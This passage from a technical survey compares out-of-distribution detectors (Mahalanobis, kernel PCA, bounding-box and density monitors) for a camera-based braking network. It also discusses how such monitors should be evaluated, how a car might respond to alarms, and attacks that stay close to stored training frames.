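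Later work modifies the Mahalanobis detector. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature vector by a power of its length, ‖z‖^β, so that β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 scales it to unit length. They choose β using only the training features, which usually works better than any fixed value. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of an input's distances to the classes. An in-distribution input is close to one class and far from the rest, so its distances vary more than those of an out-of-distribution input.

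None of these scores applies directly to the braking network, because the network estimates a distance and has no classes. An engineer could treat the clusters around the memories as classes, or fit one Gaussian to all the features, as Barkley and colleagues did when they had no labels. A single Gaussian is the extreme case of a wide centre, since its mean averages over the whole training set. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix so that it can be inverted.

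### Kernel PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. A detector can reconstruct each input from the top few directions and flag inputs with large reconstruction errors. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this works poorly on raw features and much better after a transformation Φ, chosen so that the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(y) equals a Gaussian kernel between x and y. Before applying Φ, they scale the features to length 1, following Sun and colleagues.

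The connection with density is closer than it looks. With a Gaussian kernel, Φ(x) always has length 1. If μ is now the average of Φ over the n training examples, then Φ(x)·μ is the average kernel value, which is exactly the density f(x). Therefore

‖Φ(x) − μ‖² = 1 − 2f(x) + ‖μ‖².

A detector that kept no directions at all would rank inputs by kernel density. Kernel PCA subtracts from this distance the part that lies along the q directions it keeps:

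e(x)² = 1 − 2f(x) + ‖μ‖² − ‖U_qᵀ(Φ(x) − μ)‖²,

where the columns of U_q are those directions.

This matters for rare scenes. A density threshold would flag the eight level-crossing frames, but kernel PCA can reconstruct such a frame almost perfectly, and so accept it, if one of the kept directions points towards level crossings. That direction accounts for only about 0.2% of the total variance, so a detector that keeps 99% of the variance might discard it.

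Comparing all pairs of ImageNet training images would require over a trillion kernel values, so the detector has to approximate Φ. The 2024 version used random cosine functions. A longer version, also titled *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), adds a second approximation based on 2,048 stored training examples, or *landmarks*. This approximation needs 83 MiB and takes 0.2 milliseconds per image, compared with 20 GiB and 16 milliseconds for the full neighbour search.

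The table gives the average FPR95 on four sets of unfamiliar photographs for three networks trained on ImageNet. The middle column shows results for a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive | ViT-B/16 |
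|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 87.4 | 63.2 (SSD+) | 43.2 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | – | 45.0 | 40.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 54.0 | 38.5 | 56.8 |
| Kernel PCA, random functions | 48.6 | 32.1 | 51.3 |
| Kernel PCA, landmarks | 38.2 | 20.1 | 41.9 |

Kernel PCA with landmarks beats the neighbour search on all three networks while storing about 600 times fewer examples. On the transformer, it is slightly behind the scaled Mahalanobis distance. Fang and colleagues reduced the transformer's FPR95 to 32.2% by combining both kinds of kernel PCA, which they call the new state of the art. But the combination's AUROC is 0.886, compared with 0.913 for the scaled Mahalanobis distance, so the ranking depends on the measure.

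The choice of landmarks strongly affected the result. With 2,048 random training images as landmarks, the FPR95 on the first network was 49.9%. It was 58.2% with the images on which the classifier was most confident and 38.2% with those on which it was least confident. The least confident images tend to lie at the edges of the training data, and Fang and colleagues argue that landmarks there close the largest gaps in coverage.

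This result is relevant to picking memories by the medoid rule, since medoids are by design the most central examples. It doesn't carry over directly, because landmarks define a transformation and the detector still learns its directions from the whole training set. But it is another reason to recheck the coverage after the swaps.

Kernel PCA also has settings that the simpler detectors lack. A poor kernel width ruins it, and the landmark version is the more sensitive of the two. Scaling is again indispensable. With random functions and unscaled features, a Gaussian kernel missed 94.9% of unfamiliar images. (For the landmark version without scaling, the 2025 article prints an FPR95 of 38.15% with an AUROC of 0.354. One of these must be a misprint, because that FPR95 would force the AUROC to be at least 0.58.)

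### Boxes around activations

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron took during training, and these ranges form a box. The original version clusters the training examples of each class and stores one box per cluster. The monitor flags an input whose neuron values lie outside every box of the predicted class. Each box acts as a kernel that is 1 inside and 0 outside, with a separate width for each neuron.

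The clusters are important for rejecting unseen combinations of values. In the earlier example of two channels that are always both 0 or both 1, a single box around the training data would accept an input with one 0 and one 1, as Erdil and colleagues' separate densities do. Two clusters give two tiny boxes, and that input falls outside both.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no answer with a count. They count the neurons that fall outside the limits of each box of the predicted class, and use the smallest count as the score. A class with n training images gets about √n boxes, or 70 per class on CIFAR-10. Their monitor covers several layers, and for each image channel it records the highest and lowest activation and the share of positions where the channel is active.

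On CIFAR-100, monitoring only the last layer gave an AUROC of 0.835 on clearly different images and 0.796 on similar ones. Adding three earlier layers raised the AUROC to 0.900 on clearly different images but lowered it to 0.771 on similar ones. Early layers respond to colours and textures, which differ between photographs and house numbers but not between two sets of ordinary photographs. In road scenes, these layers would probably help detect fog but do little to help detect a cyclist.

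Boxes take little computation to check and update, since a new training example can only widen them. But this also means that one mislabelled cyclist frame in a cluster stretches the box to include that frame and everything between it and the others, however many normal frames the cluster has. The same frame would contribute almost nothing to the density estimate. Gaussian monitors reduce this problem by storing each neuron's mean and standard deviation instead of its extremes, but they require the activations to have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

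### The network matters more than the formula

Sun and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 on the same four sets of photographs that Fang and colleagues used later. In Sun's tests, the neighbour distance missed 38% of the photographs on average and the Mahalanobis distance missed 63%. In Fang's tests the order reversed, with 57% for the neighbour distance and 43% for the Mahalanobis distance. The architecture and the test images were the same, so the reversal must come from how each network was trained or from details of the implementation.

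In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tried to predict such reversals by measuring how far a classifier's features show *neural collapse*, in which all training examples of a class shrink towards their average. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better than scores that follow the shape of the data when features were strongly collapsed, and worse otherwise. A simple model used only these measurements to pick a shortlist of detectors for a new network. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the performance gap between the strongest single detector used everywhere and the best possible choice.

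This fits the algebra. One centre per class describes the data perfectly if every class has shrunk to a point, so storing more examples adds nothing. If a class is spread out or has several parts, a single kernel wide enough to cover it also covers empty space, and a detector needs many narrower kernels or some other way to follow the shape.

The next table compares the detectors. In it, n is the number of training examples, and "Frequency" means whether the number of similar training examples affects a new input's score.

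| Detector | Stores | Work per input | Relies on | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density over memories | Medoids and cluster sizes | One distance per memory | A distance and a bandwidth that suit all scenes | Yes, if k is above 1 |
| Nearest memory | Medoids | One distance per memory | Every stored example being valid | No |
| k-th neighbour | All n feature vectors, or a sample | One distance per vector | Unfamiliar inputs being far away in feature space | Yes, if k is large |
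| LOF | All n vectors and their densities | One distance per vector | Sparse regions being as valid as dense ones | Only relative to the neighbourhood |
| Mahalanobis | Class averages, one covariance matrix | One matrix product, one distance per class | Gaussian classes with equal covariance | Hardly |
| Simplified Hopfield energy | Class averages | One inner product | Compact classes, longer features for familiar inputs | No |
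| Kernel PCA | Landmarks or random functions, kept directions | A few thousand kernel values, one projection | Familiar inputs lying near a curved surface | Partly |
| PatchCore | Selected patch features | Every patch against every stored patch | Novelty showing up in single patches | Hardly |
| Boxes | Two limits per neuron and cluster | Two comparisons per neuron and box | Clean data and compact clusters | No |

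None of these benchmarks includes a density over a few medoids, so nobody knows where it would rank. It is slow because it compares whole images. Comparing 145 stored feature vectors of 2,048 numbers each instead would take about 300,000 multiplications, far fewer than even the Mahalanobis distance needs.

### When frequency is worth counting

The benchmarks also can't show whether frequency is useful, because CIFAR's classes are equal in size and ImageNet's are nearly equal. In driving data, some scenes are much more common than others, and whether frequency is useful depends on why a scene is rare.

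Counting similar examples is worthwhile if the stored set may contain mistakes that nobody will check, or if the monitored network performs worse on scenes it rarely saw. The counts must also reflect separate encounters, and the features must vary in few enough ways for differences in frequency to affect the score noticeably. If a person has reviewed the stored examples and the network handles the rare ones well, the counts mainly produce false alarms, and the distance to the nearest stored example is the better score.

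An engineer can test, without any unfamiliar data, whether the cluster counts add information beyond distance. The engineer groups normal frames held back from training by their distance to the nearest memory, then compares the network's errors near large and small clusters within each group. If the errors are clearly larger near small clusters, the counts add information. If the errors are about the same, the engineer can leave the counts out of the monitor.

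## What a low-density alarm does and does not show

An alarm on a camera frame is worth acting on only if a chain of inferences holds:

1. The frame has a low estimated density.
2. It is therefore unlike the training data.
3. The network is therefore likely to get it wrong.
4. The car should therefore do something about it.

The monitor computes only the first of these. The rest is inference, and it can fail at every step.

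### Low density without a shift

A frame from the level crossing can match a stored training frame exactly and still have a very low density, because so few training frames look like it. Li and colleagues make the distinction explicit. An anomaly may simply come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution, whereas an OOD input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to

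p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where p(x) is the training density. The monitor estimates the denominator and has no information about the numerator.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a badly wrong model detects unfamiliar inputs better than the true training density does. The training data and the unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking inputs by the true density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that places the centre of the training data far to the left gives 0.921, because it flags only large values. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the true density's would stay at 0.855. The example is therefore weaker evidence against using density than it first appears, since the true density is a reasonably safe choice when we don't know where unfamiliar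 inputs will fall.

In an experiment on ImageNet features, researchers fitted one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a cruder one. As the model's fit to the training data worsened, detection steadily improved. The bandwidth h that makes held-out normal frames most probable may therefore not give the best detector.

### Even a perfect density depends on the representation

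Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that would stand even if the engineer knew the training density exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it changes when someone re-expresses the input in a way that stretches some regions and squeezes others. If z = f(x) for a smooth, invertible f, then

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

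Suppose x has density e^(−x) for x above 0. The same quantity can also be written as u = 1 − e^(−x) or v = 1 − e^(−2x).

| Input | Density of x | Density of u | Density of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.55 |
| x = 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 1.36 |
| x = 5 | 0.007 | 1 | 74 |

All three versions carry the same information, but a density threshold on x flags the input at 5, one on u can't separate any inputs, and one on v flags the input at 0.1. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in any number of dimensions, a suitable change of variable can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. They argue that, given unlimited data, a detector's decision shouldn't depend on the representation, because changing the representation doesn't change the object in front of the camera.

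They also construct an image in which nearly all pixels are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. The exact density marks the dark grey ones as outliers, because the white pixels fall in such a narrow range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. (The article prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities work out only with 1/1001.)

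Strictly speaking, this objection doesn't apply to the memory monitor, because its score uses distances and not volumes. Re-expressing the images changes nothing as long as the distances between them stay the same. In practice the distances would change, because an engineer who changed the image format would compute SSIM on the new numbers. Many cameras, for instance, store roughly the square root of the light's intensity. Two blank windows with intensities 50 and 100 are 0.45 apart, but only 0.24 apart after taking square roots, so a cut-off of 0.3 would give an alarm in only one of the two formats.

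So the arbitrary choice is now the distance instead of the coordinates. This is some progress, because Le Lan and Dinh advise making prior assumptions explicit, and one can write down and test the assumption that "images that look alike to a person are alike". But that assumption is about human eyesight, and the alarm's usefulness depends on which images the braking network treats alike.

Le Lan and Dinh also recommend dividing the training density by a background density, because the stretching factors then cancel. This requires guessing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, which is the same unknown numerator as before. Using a plain density threshold already amounts to guessing that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the engineer used.

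### Unfamiliar inputs that the network handles

Even if the frame is unlike anything in training, the network may still handle it correctly. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulated cart that balances a hinged pole. (The team includes all four people who built the memory monitor.) A network with one hidden layer pushes the cart left or right. The system is safe while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre.

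The researchers varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, running 100 simulations per setting. They used a Gaussian KDE to score how closely each 20-step run resembled runs under the training conditions. The density peaked only at the training conditions and fell sharply for many other settings, even though the cart stayed well inside its limits. Changing the pole's mass did little harm on average, but stronger gravity and a certain range of pole lengths caused failures.

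The comparison is a little unfair to the density estimate. A 20-step run consists of 80 numbers, and in 80 dimensions a kernel estimate can drop sharply after a small change. A wider kernel might have made it less sensitive. But no bandwidth would have shown that extra mass is harmless and extra gravity isn't, because that depends on the controller, which the density calculation doesn't include.

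Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023) prove in *DC4L* that if a shift leaves the correct labels unchanged, a classifier's error rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the new and the training distribution. (This is the largest gap between the probabilities of any one set of images under the two distributions.) The bound limits the rise in error when the distance is small, but a large distance doesn't imply that the error rate rises at all. The bound is also weak for images, since faint noise on every picture can push the distance close to its maximum of 1.

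### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

A network can also fail on a familiar frame, which no density threshold will catch. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that OOD detection is the wrong test for a monitor. They would instead measure the share of the network's wrong predictions that the monitor catches (recall) and the share of the monitor's alarms that correspond to wrong predictions (precision).

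They simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the test sets' labels, to see how much the two goals differ. They paired each of three training sets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. They used two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

The network always misclassifies images from new classes, so every alarm the perfect detector raised on them was justified. But in most of these tests it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary test images. In the tests with altered and attacked images, it missed more of the errors, and many of its alarms were on images that the network had classified correctly. It is also unclear which altered images should count as OOD. At one level of added brightness, for example,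 accuracy had dropped by about 13% but was still above 80%.

The 7% depends on the mix of images in the test, and on a road it would probably be much worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 frames are unfamiliar and the network gets all of them wrong, and it gets 1% of the familiar frames wrong. That is 100 errors on unfamiliar frames and 999 on familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would catch 9% of the errors. (Counting errors treats them as equal, however, and misjudging the distance to a car by two metres is not like missing a cyclist.)

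Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on the 54 tests, and the monitors ranked differently at detecting errors than at detecting OOD images. The box monitor had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images.

Nobody can see the network's errors while the car is driving, because that would take the true distance to the cyclist, and a car that had this distance wouldn't need the network. As Lin and colleagues note in *DC4L*, a classifier's accuracy on the data it receives in use is unknown, whereas a monitor can measure unfamiliarity from the input alone. This is compatible with Guérin and colleagues' proposal, which would change how engineers test monitors and not what monitors compute. Errors are easy to count on a labelled test set or in a simulator like CARLA, which holds the true distance. Yang and colleagues could have reported how far off the braking network was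 on the frames that the monitor flagged and on those it passed.

Still, a labelled test set covers only the unusual inputs that somebody thought to include. A monitor chosen because it catches errors in rain and fog may miss errors caused by a cyclist. For inputs nobody thought to test, unfamiliarity may be the only warning available, so it seems worth continuing to measure, but not reporting as if it were the error rate.

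Guérin and colleagues suggest fitting a monitor only to the training examples that the network gets right. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple box monitor raised its average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision still at 0.68. In the same way, an engineer choosing memories for the braking system would first discard the training frames on which the network badly misjudges the distance.

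### The closest memory and the heat map

A density of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.92 means little to a driver. The memories offer something easier to look at, namely the stored frame closest to the new one and a heat map of where the two differ. In the 2024 article, Yang and colleagues make the heat map as follows:

1. Copy the new frame.
2. Compare it with the closest memory around each pixel, which gives every pixel a difference value.
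3. Paint each pixel of the copy whose value exceeds a colour threshold.

(The pseudocode names step 2 after SSIM, which is high where images agree. The rule makes sense only if the map holds distances.)

The heat maps highlighted the cyclist and, in a frame from the road attack, the lines. Yang and colleagues suggest that drivers could use such pictures to decide whether to stay in automatic mode, and designers could use them to find a fix. The second use is much more plausible. A driver with about a second before a collision has no time to study a picture. An engineer reviewing past alarms does, and a series of heat maps with cyclists marked in red is a clear hint about which training data to collect.

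However, the map shows how the frame differs from a memory, not what misled the braking network, because the program that draws the map doesn't use that network. The map also marks harmless differences, so the outline of the car ahead may turn red just because the car is slightly further left than in the memory.

When the density sums over several memories, the picture can also fail to show why the alarm went off. At the level crossing, the density is low even though the closest memory looks almost the same as the frame and the map is nearly blank. The operator would need to see the cluster size as well.

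Yang and colleagues believe that a decision is more likely to be correct if the system can present evidence for it. That doesn't quite hold here, because some stored example is always the closest, so a false alarm comes with a picture just as a true one does. The content of the picture could help if people can use it to tell false alarms from true ones, but nobody has tested that. Both articles support their claims with a few illustrative images and no study of drivers or engineers. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts*, observe that work on detecting shifts generally assumes that an operator can understand and handle whatever the detector finds. They propose to explain a shift by showing how the original data map onto the new data, but their experiments are also preliminary.

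### What the car does next

After an alarm, the car can hand over to a person, slow down or stop, or try to repair the input. Lin and Lee object that if no person is there to help, merely abstaining means doing nothing. When a person is there, needless alarms also do harm. In hospitals, for example, over-cautious monitors cause alarm fatigue, which endangers patients.

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, and stopping prevents it, then stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about one in 1,000. Easing off the accelerator is less disruptive, so it is worthwhile at an even lower chance. The density doesn't measure the chance of a crash. A painted line that often led to a crash could have the same density as a light fog that might be harmless.

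Lin and Lee therefore propose monitoring safety directly. In Lin and colleagues' method, a second network predicts the vehicle's next five positions. The monitor computes the smallest predicted gap to any obstacle, subtracts the required distance, and raises an alarm if the result is below a safety margin that adapts to recent prediction errors. To keep the margin from growing too large, the system trains extra predictors on the situations it predicted badly and switches between them.

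The table compares this with using the prediction alone, in simulations of a small car steered by LiDAR and of a car on a race track. Recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted.

| Test | Recall, bare prediction | Recall, full method | Precision, bare prediction | Precision, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five laser rays missing | 0.48 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Noisy laser rays | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
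| Up to five other cars | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The full method misses few violations but raises more false alarms. On average, it warned nearly five steps ahead, the maximum it allows. Its guarantee holds under any shift, but only as an average over time, so the steps where the margin fails to cover the prediction error could come just before a collision. With the settings used here, the margin is guaranteed to cover the error in about 80% of the steps of a 200-step run, and this figure approaches 90% as the run gets longer.

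A more serious limitation for the braking system is that the method assumes error-free knowledge of the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. The braking network misjudged the distance to the cyclist, so a safety monitor that relied on that estimate could have predicted a safe gap until the impact. This is the best argument for keeping an input monitor as well, since a low density is a reason to distrust the measurements used in the safety prediction.

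Repairing the input suits a different kind of shift. *DC4L* summarises a batch of images by their brightness, contrast and entropy (a measure of disorder). A learned policy then applies a sequence of corrections, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness, and stops when they no longer bring the batch much closer to a set of clean images. On ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificial noise, blur and bad weather, Lin and colleagues improved average accuracy by up to 14.21%. The approach relies on the shift lasting across frames, as snow does, and on the original content still being present under the corruption. A cyclist is a different object from a car, not a corrupted image of one, so a correction that made the cyclist frame resemble the training data would stop the alarm without removing the danger.

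### An attacker who stays close to a memory

The unfamiliar inputs discussed so far mostly arise by accident, but an attacker could look for inputs that mislead the network and still lie close to a stored training example. The SSIM distance allows this because it is designed to reflect how similar images look to people, and many attacks on image networks use changes too faint for people to notice.

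In a window whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50, adding an unrelated pattern with a standard deviation of 2 gives a distance of about 0.03 from the original. If the whole frame is like that, then by the triangle inequality its distance to every memory changes by at most 0.03, which is small compared with a covering distance of 0.2. In smooth areas such as clear sky, the same pattern gives a larger distance of 0.25. Keeping the memories secret wouldn't help much, because an attacker who starts from an ordinary frame is already close to one of them.

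The painted lines don't test this, because that attack targeted the driving network and wasn't designed to evade a monitor. Le Lan and Dinh mention a different method, in which someone who controls how a system encodes its inputs could change which inputs a density detector flags without altering the density model.

A detector is harder to evade when it checks many inputs together. *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) describes an adversary that changed the shape of a data set while preserving its mean, its covariance and the distances between neighbours. Detectors based on those statistics could miss the change, but a kernel two-sample test, which uses kernel values to compare a batch with a reference set, still found it. When the adversary also had to preserve the kernel statistic, it apparently couldn't find a solution within the computing limit. Such a test might expose a steady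 stream of doctored images, but it would be of little use against one altered road sign that a car passes once.
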